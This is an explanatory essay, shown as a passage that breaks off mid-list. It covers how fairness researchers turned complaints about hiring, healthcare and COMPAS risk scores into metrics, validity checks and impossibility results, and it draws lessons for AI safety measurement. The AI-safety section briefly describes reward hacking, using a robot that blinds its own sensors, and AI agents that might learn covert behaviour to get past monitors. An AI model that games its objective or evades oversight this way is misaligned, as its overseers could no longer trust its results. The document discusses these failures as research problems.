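# What algorithmic fairness metrics teach about turning AI safety concerns into measurable problems

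## Measuring harm: the basic ideas and a short history

Algorithmic fairness researchers study whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, treat groups of people unjustly. Much of their work involves turning moral or legal complaints into quantities that other people can compute, compare between systems and write into rules. Researchers in the neighboring field of AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, also want to measure their concerns, but they started later. Fairness researchers have already made many of the mistakes in this kind of measurement, so anyone who wants to measure safety can learn from their record.

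### From a complaint to a number

Suppose a company uses a program that reads each job application and either selects the applicant for an interview or rejects them. Some of the women who applied complain that the program is unfair to women. They may well be right, but their complaint is not yet precise enough to compute anything from.

Suppose that 200 women and 200 men applied, and suppose for the moment that somebody knows which of them would do the job well. Every applicant then falls into one of four boxes, depending on what the tool did and whether it was correct. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix. Here it is for both groups:

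| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would do the job well | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Women who would not | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Men who would do the job well | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Men who would not | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the women, 48 are true positives, 12 false positives, 32 false negatives and 108 true negatives. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here that outcome is doing the job well, and the base rate is 40% for women and 50% for men. We can calculate four more rates from the table.

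- Selection rate, the share of all applicants whom the tool selects: 30% of women (60 of 200) and 50% of men (100 of 200).
- False positive rate, the share selected among people who would not do the job well: 10% of women (12 of 120) and 20% of men (20 of 100).
- False negative rate, the share rejected among people who would do it well: 40% of women (32 of 80) and 20% of men (20 of 100).
- Positive predictive value, the share who would do well among the people selected: 80% for women (48 of 60) and 80% for men (80 of 100).

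The complaint now has at least two numerical versions. The tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men, and US guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. It also rejects good female candidates at twice the rate of good male ones. The vendor replies that four in five of the women the tool selects would do well, and the same is true of the men, so an employer has no reason to trust a "select" less when the applicant is a woman. All of these figures are correct, and the disagreement is about which rate should be used to judge fairness.

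The names of the error rates don't show who is harmed. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. When a court uses a program to predict reoffending, a false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will commit a new crime, and that person can lose their liberty because of it.

### What the numbers stand for

Filling in the table requires knowing who would do well, including among the people who never got an interview, and no employer knows this. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its vocabulary for this problem from the social sciences, where people have long measured things they cannot see, such as intelligence or social class. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as fairness, safety or being a good employee. An operationalization is the set of choices that turns a construct into a procedure for producing a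 number. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct.

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example that fits the invented company. An employer wants to measure employee quality and uses past salary as the proxy. Existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, then carry over into the measure of quality. The confusion matrix would not reveal this, because the employer would have used salary to decide which row each applicant belongs in. If the tool rejected a capable woman with low pay, the matrix would count her as a true negative, meaning a correct decision.

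Even a simple proxy rests on more than one assumption. Jacobs and Wallach examine income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Anyone who infers status directly from recorded income assumes that a person's true income matches their status and that their recorded income matches their true income. The first assumption is doubtful, since an artist can have great wealth and little income. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month. Human Rights Watch reported that a person whose employer paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits.

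Social scientists check measures for reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Validity is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusions people draw from it. To assess it, researchers check whether the measure covers the whole construct, agrees with other good measures of the same thing, tracks something else by accident, and predicts what it should. For example, Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents.

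But agreement between measures proves little if they share a flaw. A risk score that counts arrests as crimes will agree with other scores that do the same. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that validity is a matter of degree, so researchers can't establish it once and for all. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their vocabulary to the use of language models as judges in evaluations.

Such numbers usually come from a benchmark or an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For hiring tools, it might be a thousand fictional applications that a tester runs through every product on the market. In an audit, a system's developer or an outsider examines the system against stated criteria. An auditor of the invented company might begin with the table above, and should ask how the company filled in the rows.

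### The first attempt, 1966 to 1976

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced many of machine learning's definitions of fairness back to people who studied school and job tests. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers with 15 or more employees and by agencies, including universities, that take federal money. People immediately asked whether standardized tests broke the new law.

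In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses one line, fitted to all students together, that predicts college grades from test scores. The test is biased for Black students if the line's predictions for them are consistently too low or too high. Cleary applied this to SAT scores and grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they went on to get. These findings are less conclusive than they seem because grades are also a proxy, and, as Hutchinson and Mitchell remark, the SAT may be biased and grades even more so.

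Also in 1966, Robert Guion wrote that hiring is unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired for it. He recognized that nobody can observe a person's chance of success.

In 1971, Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's approach ignored the different error rates that arise when groups have different base rates. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. That same year, Richard Darlington restated both definitions as correlations and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership.

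A worked case shows how far apart they are. Say that group membership correlates at 0.2 with success, and test scores correlate at 0.5 with success. By Cleary's definition, scores on a fair test correlate with group membership at 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5). By Thorndike's, the figure is 0.2. Darlington considered two further definitions, which give 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5) and zero. No test can satisfy any two of these at once. Cleary's also has an odd consequence: the worse a test predicts success, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group membership and still count as fair. (The translation of Cleary's idea into correlations assumes normally distributed variables.)

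By 1976 Nancy Cole, Robert Linn, and Nancy Petersen with Melvin Novick had written down most of the criteria that machine learning researchers now use. Not all of them were advocates; Linn, for one, introduced his criterion without recommending it. The invented hiring tool passes one test out of five:

| Who and when | What has to be equal for women and men | Modern name | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
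| Darlington, 1971 (zero correlation) | Roughly, the selection rate | Demographic parity | 30% and 50%, fails |
| Thorndike, 1971 | People selected divided by people who would succeed | None | 0.75 and 1.00, fails |
| Cole, 1973 | Share selected among those who would succeed | Equality of opportunity | 60% and 80%, fails |
| Linn, 1973 | Positive predictive value | Predictive parity | 80% and 80%, passes |
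| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | False negative rate and false positive rate | Equalized odds | 40% and 20%; 10% and 20%, fails |

In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness in testing. After that, research on definitions almost stopped. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because the field had found no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair. This was partly because each formula contained a value judgment, and Linn had urged in 1976 that people deal with those values explicitly. Petersen and Novick thought that parity criteria could legitimize the discrimination they were supposed to correct, and wanted to put an explicit social value on equal opportunity instead. Hutchinson and Mitchell argue that the work stalled because researchers became absorbed in identifying fairness unambiguously and drifted away from what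 society, politics and the law needed.

Test makers still use a narrower technique, differential item functioning, which Janice Scheuneman introduced in 1979. It checks, for each test question, whether people of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever their group. This is practical largely because test makers can use the total score on the same test as their measure of ability. For the same reason, the technique will miss bias that runs through the whole test.

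Meanwhile, officials acted without a settled theory of fairness. The 1978 guidelines compared groups by the ratio of their selection rates. In 1981, the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants only against members of their own ethnic group, without first holding a public debate. After much public debate, Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### The second attempt, from about 2012

Interest in defining fairness revived with machine learning. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized the requirement that similar people be treated similarly, which includes Guion's definition as a special case. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion that Cole had published in 1973. That same year, ProPublica drew wider public attention to the subject by reporting racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. By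 2018 there were so many definitions that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues set out to catalogue them in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, where they complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology".

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes how a workshop at a machine learning conference grew into its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The conference first met in 2018 as FAT* and is now called FAccT. It drew lawyers and social scientists as well as programmers, which gave this attempt to measure fairness a better chance of staying in touch with the public than the one in the 1970s.

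### AI safety takes up the same ambition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that talk of extreme scenarios led to needless speculation, and offered problems "ready for experimentation today". It focused on accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out somebody's phone because people cannot check every item (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out strategies (safe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

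Amodei and colleagues' discussion of side effects illustrates the problem of operationalizing a construct, in this case harmful disruption. One could penalize a robot for any difference between the current state of the world and the starting state, but then it would resist every change, including changes that people make. One could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Or one could penalize "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's choice of actions can influence its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not, so this measure would rate a robot with such a button as nearly powerless.

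*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into four areas: robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring for hazards, alignment with values that are hard to specify, and "systemic safety", meaning the security and soundness of the setting where people run the systems. The paper called for benchmarks of extreme events and a testbed to screen models for hazardous capabilities. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), monitoring and systemic effects make this agenda broader than the 2016 one.

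Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that systems will optimize whatever people can measure, and that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once it is optimized. As the story goes, a governor of Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. Volkswagen designed cars to get past emissions monitors, and the researchers thought it conceivable that AI agents would learn similar covert behavior.

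Both agendas drew criticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and points out what such frameworks do not adequately address. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more broadly that safety depends on the people, organizations and incentives around a system, so no technical fix can ensure it. Fairness researchers also disagreed about whether technical fixes could be enough.

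Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and security as related problems. Other writers connected fairness more closely to AI safety. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared designing an AI system to drafting a contract. Neither the designer nor the drafter can foresee every circumstance, so what they write down routinely differs from what they want. On this view, a hiring tool that should select on ability but also selects on gender has the same defect as a robot that games its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called fairness and bias problems "fundamentally alignment problems". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise described biased algorithms as a case of "social value misalignment".

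Fairness and safety research are related, but they can start from different places. Dean and colleagues observe that fairness researchers translate criteria that human institutions already use, while safety researchers have tended to hope that a system can learn what people want by observing them. A fairness researcher could begin from a statute such as the Civil Rights Act, but in 2016 safety researchers had no comparable law for systems such as cleaning robots.

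Between the complaint about the hiring tool and a rule that somebody can enforce lie seven steps, and a worry about AI safety has to get through the same ones:

1. State the harm: who suffers what, and through which decision.
2. Define it, which means choosing among criteria such as Cole's and Linn's.
3. Choose the data, including the record that decides who counts as a success.
4. Test validity, to see whether the number supports the conclusions people want to draw from it.
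5. Set the boundary: decide how much of the recruiter, the job advertisement and the rest of the company belongs to the system under study.
6. Publish the results, with or without the name of the product.
7. Legislate, by writing a threshold or a duty to measure into law.

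## Stating the harm before choosing a measure

The women who complained about the hiring tool could point to interviews they had lost. Suppose the company also uses a language model to write its job advertisements, and the model calls every engineer "he". Women could reasonably object to that even if none of them has lost anything yet, but the confusion matrix would not measure what they object to. Anyone who wants to measure it has to say what the harm is, and then choose another observable quantity to represent it.

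Researchers call the lost interviews an allocational harm, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. The advertisements cause representational harm, in which a system demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others, or fails to recognize that it exists. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package for fairness checks, illustrates this last failure with a search engine that lists historical sites near St. Louis but leaves out Cahokia, the remains of a large Native American city. The guide also describes quality-of-service harms, as when face recognition works less well for some people than for others. According to the guide, the package is best suited to allocational and quality-of-service harms because those are the easiest to measure.

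### What 146 papers were worried about

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language, such as translation systems and toxicity detectors. It sorts the papers once by the harm that motivated the work and again by what the proposed technique measured or reduced. A paper can fall into several categories, and the table leaves out 20 surveys.

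| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behavior and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The top row shows the worst mismatch. Thirty papers (21%) cited harms such as losing a job, and only four offered a way to measure or reduce them. A typical argument was that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system, contain gender stereotypes, so a résumé filter built on them might reject women. Many researchers justified their work with an imagined effect like this and never measured it.

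In 16% of the papers the motive was vague or missing. One paper warned of "scaling up social injustice" without explaining what the injustice was. Another 32% showed no apparent moral concern and often dealt with system performance instead. Wanting a translation system to make fewer mistakes is a good motive, but it isn't enough to determine which mistakes matter most.

Researchers also used the term "racial bias" for different things: embeddings that place African American names nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Even the toxicity case contains several possible harms. Platforms might remove more of these tweets, speakers might feel forced to change how they write, and other people might come to think worse of the dialect. The gap in toxicity scores does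 not show how large any of these harms is. Researchers could measure the first by counting removals, but they would probably have to ask people to measure the other two.

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, even when the answers seem obvious. Their count of papers stops at May 2020 and depends on their judgment in sorting them. Later work found faults in many stereotype benchmarks, so even techniques that matched the researchers' motives may not have measured what they were supposed to.

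### Disagreements about values and about measurement

Stating the harm is difficult partly because people disagree about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that its legitimate interpretations vary with context and sometimes conflict. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who sets out four interpretations of equal opportunity alone. In their view, a comparison of rates between groups could capture at most one or two of these.

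Jacobs and Wallach separate disagreements about values from disagreements about measurement. Suppose two hospital managers agree that equally sick patients should get equal help. They might still disagree about whether to measure sickness by counting diagnoses or by using laboratory results, and data can help them decide. But if one of them thinks help should go wherever it saves the most money, data can't settle the argument. Jacobs and Wallach complain that computer scientists often present disputes about values in mathematical form, where the people affected can't easily take part.

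### Cost in place of illness

The hospital managers are invented, but a real hospital faced much the same choice. US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year.

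Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest. They had an academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Nobody can directly observe how much a patient would benefit from the program. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the manufacturer used future medical costs as a proxy for need. The tool uses a year of insurance claims to predict the patient's medical costs in the following year. It does not use race as an input.

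At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The reason was that hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample was insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' distrust and doctors' attitudes. In one randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive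 care when they saw a Black doctor.

### Why a check on cost would have missed the fault

An auditor could easily have approved this tool after running the obvious test, which compares predicted and actual costs in each group. The tool was well calibrated, since a given score meant roughly the same cost for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. But this test only checks how well the tool predicts cost, which is the proxy. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped either, because the predictions would have reproduced the lower spending on Black patients more faithfully.

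A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those whom the tool automatically identified, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Under the 1978 hiring guidelines, White patients would have been the group with a grievance. Seeing the problem requires knowing how sick the patients were.

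*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes this as a well-known case of label bias. The label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict, and here it was wrong in a way that depended on race. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* distinguishes systematic errors, which reduce validity, from random errors, which reduce reliability. This error is systematic, so data from more patients would not average it out. Jacobs and Wallach give a simpler example from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Even a million profiles would therefore give the wrong height gap between them.

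### Seven questions about validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, each of which asks something different of a measure. Here are the seven, applied to the cost score as a measure of health need:

| Validity | Question | The cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients generally cost more. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | No. Cost also depends on access to care. |
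| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Overall, yes. Cost and illness correlate strongly, which hides the gap between groups. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Yes. Equally ill patients cost different amounts depending on race. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its designers did not build in? | Not equally well. The same score goes with worse blood pressure in Black patients. |
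| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Barely. Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and White patients 1.2, but their average score percentiles were 52 and 50. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sick Black patients miss out on extra care, which widens existing health gaps. |

The table leaves out two parts of content validity. The first is contestedness, which means the designers should say which interpretation of the construct they are measuring. The health systems did this reasonably well when they equated benefit with need. The second is structural, and concerns whether the formula combines its components in a way that matches how they relate to each other.

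The cost score does best on the validity checks that are easiest to run. It looks plausible and, like the risk scores that count arrests as crimes, would probably agree with rival products. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the tool's inputs and scores alongside patients' medical records to detect that the score failed on predictive validity, and outside researchers rarely get such access to a commercial product.

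The question about content validity, by contrast, needed no data. Someone could have asked in a meeting what affects a patient's costs apart from illness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people could have anticipated many known harms by asking questions like this. That seems plausible, but they chose cases where the harm was already known, so their examples can't show how often such questions would reveal a fault in advance or raise a false alarm.

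Consequential validity differs from the other kinds of validity because a measure can be accurate and still fail it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who uses people's standing height to decide where the countertop goes. Even if the heights are correct, a person in a wheelchair can't reach the counter.

### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated how much the tool's flaw mattered. They simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could do exactly this, because the simulation used illness data from the year the tool was meant to predict.

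They then trained new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label each one predicted, and tested them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of the model's top 3% of patients when it predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For a third model, which predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, the share was between those two figures.

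Changing the label made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost label and 12.1% under the illness label. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might care about this, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the program exists partly to reduce spending. They add, however, that such programs work mostly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on things like primary care.

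Human review did not correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. The new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

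### Which harms attract measures

The manufacturer favored costs partly because insurers already record them. Convenience may also influence which harms researchers study. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility, together accounted for about a tenth.

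The researchers also assigned a main type of harm to each measure:

- Interpersonal harm, 29%. This sounds broad, but nearly half of these are privacy measures, and none covers violence that technology makes easier.
- Social system harm, 26%. About two-thirds of these are transparency measures. The whole category deals with loss of information or damage to the environment, and contains nothing on cultural, socio-economic or political harm.
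- Allocational harm, 25%.
- Representational harm, 13%.
- Quality-of-service harm, 7%.

Measures of allocation outnumber measures of representation by almost two to one, whereas Blodgett and colleagues found the opposite in language technology. Both results would make sense if researchers measure what is easiest to measure. A lending tool produces decisions that anyone can count by group, and a word embedding produces distances between words.

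Rismani and colleagues borrow safety engineering's distinction between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm a person then experiences. A model that often completes sentences offensively, for example, is a hazard. In their review, they found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, so a reader often could not tell what counts as a bad score.

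The database search ended in August 2023 and covered peer-reviewed computing papers, so it misses most recent evaluations of general-purpose models. Some of the gaps may have closed since then.

### Questions to ask about a proposed measure

- Who suffers the harm, what happens to them, and why is it wrong?
- Does the measure capture that harm, or an earlier event that someone assumes will lead to it?
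- Which interpretation of the construct did the designers choose, and who would object to it?
- What could change the proxy while the construct stays the same? Does this happen more in some groups than in others?
- Has anyone compared the measure with evidence that does not share the same proxy?
- What result would count as unacceptable, and who decided that?
- If people act on the number, who gains and who loses?

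## Choosing between definitions of fairness that conflict

In the hiring example, the applicants complained about error rates, the vendor cited predictive value in response, and both had correct figures. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that, in most realistic cases, no tool can be fair by both standards. They were responding to a dispute over software that can affect whether a person waits for trial at home or in jail.

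### Six definitions

Hiding each applicant's gender from the tool would not be enough, because other data, such as the name of a women's college, can reveal it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such data redundant encodings. Most definitions of fairness therefore concern the tool's decisions. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures, most of which handle only one attribute at a time.

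Six definitions are enough to follow the dispute. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, and Y is 1 if the person has the outcome the tool predicts. D is 1 if the tool selects or flags the person, and S is the person's score. P(D = 1 | A = a) means the share of group a the tool selects or flags. A tool satisfies a definition in this list if it produces the same value for every group.

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = a). The tool selects the same share of each group. The moral idea is that a person's group should make no difference to their chance of getting something valuable, such as a job.
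- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Good candidates have the same chance of selection in every group, and so do bad ones. The idea is that people who would turn out the same deserve the same chance.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). This is the half of equalized odds that concerns good candidates. People who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one, and there is no requirement for people who would default.
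- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a). A positive result is equally trustworthy in every group, so nobody has a reason to discount it because of who received it.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a), for every score s. This extends the same idea to the whole range of scores. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for men than for women, a judge would have an incentive to treat men and women with that score differently, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out.

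Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If most flagged women have scores just above the cutoff and most flagged men have scores far above it, flags will be correct more often for men, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability for both groups.

Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds or equal opportunity to demographic parity. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, which can easily happen by accident when there is little data on women. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect prediction. If 40% of women and 50% of men would do the job well, an employer who selected exactly those people would violate it. Equalized odds always allows perfect prediction, and it moves the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the employer, who can respond by collecting better data.

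The sixth definition, individual fairness, compares people instead of groups. It comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and for a yes-or-no decision it can be written like this:

|M(i) − M(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Here M(i) is the probability that the tool selects person i, and d(i, j) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different persons i and j are with respect to the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is called a Lipschitz condition. It expresses the moral idea that similar people deserve similar treatment, and it rules out some unfair selections that demographic parity allows. For example, an employer could satisfy demographic parity by interviewing the right number of women, but deliberately choose unqualified ones to make women look less capable.

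Choosing the metric d is difficult because it requires deciding which differences between people matter, and that decision involves almost all of the moral judgment. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose one, which would be public and open to revision. Without an agreed metric, nobody can check whether a tool satisfies the definition, so the dispute over COMPAS was about fairness between groups.

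### ProPublica and Northpointe

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. The company calculated them from 137 questions, which the defendant answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None of the questions was about race. The dispute began when *Machine Bias*, an article for the news site ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), accused the software of bias against Black defendants.

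ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the numbers came from. The journalists obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and kept the people whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched public records for new arrests. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labeled 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated anything higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The percentages below follow from its counts:

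| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its accusation on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had labeled White defendants low risk much more often than Black defendants.

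Northpointe replied that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black (63%) or White (59%). ProPublica did not really dispute this, and had published both percentages itself. Anthony Flores and two colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found that the scores were well calibrated.

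Northpointe and ProPublica divided the same counts by different totals. Northpointe calculated what share of the people COMPAS had flagged went on to reoffend, while ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged. A judge looking at a high score has good reason to want Northpointe's figure, but a defendant who is not going to commit another crime will care more about ProPublica's.

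In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked whether the choice of cutoff, or differences between defendants other than race, explained the gap in error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but the gap persisted at a cutoff of 7 and among defendants with few prior offenses. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

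*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both calculations could be right

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was a consequence of the property that Northpointe was defending. Her argument needs only the confusion matrix and some algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p. In this group:

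1. pN people will reoffend, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR).
2. Of the people the tool flags, a share PPV (the positive predictive value) are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend.

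N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions with at least one true positive, whether a computer or a person makes them. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal across the groups and the first is not. The false positive rates must then differ, unless the last two factors multiply to zero, as they would for a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

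Suppose a court uses a tool to score two groups of 1,000 people on their risk of reoffending. In one group 50% will reoffend, and in the other 30% will. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both groups.

| | The 50% group | The 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
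| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the 50% group. This unintended gap arises because the 50% group has more flagged people, and therefore more mistaken flags, spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

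The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found. Even with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both races, COMPAS would have had false positive rates of 42% and 26% at the base rates in ProPublica's data, a gap of about 16 points, compared with 21 in the real data.

These base rates count arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates and every fairness measure that uses them are wrong.

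### The same problem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome. This is slightly stricter than the definition above, because the score also has to equal the true rate.
- Balance for the negative class. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
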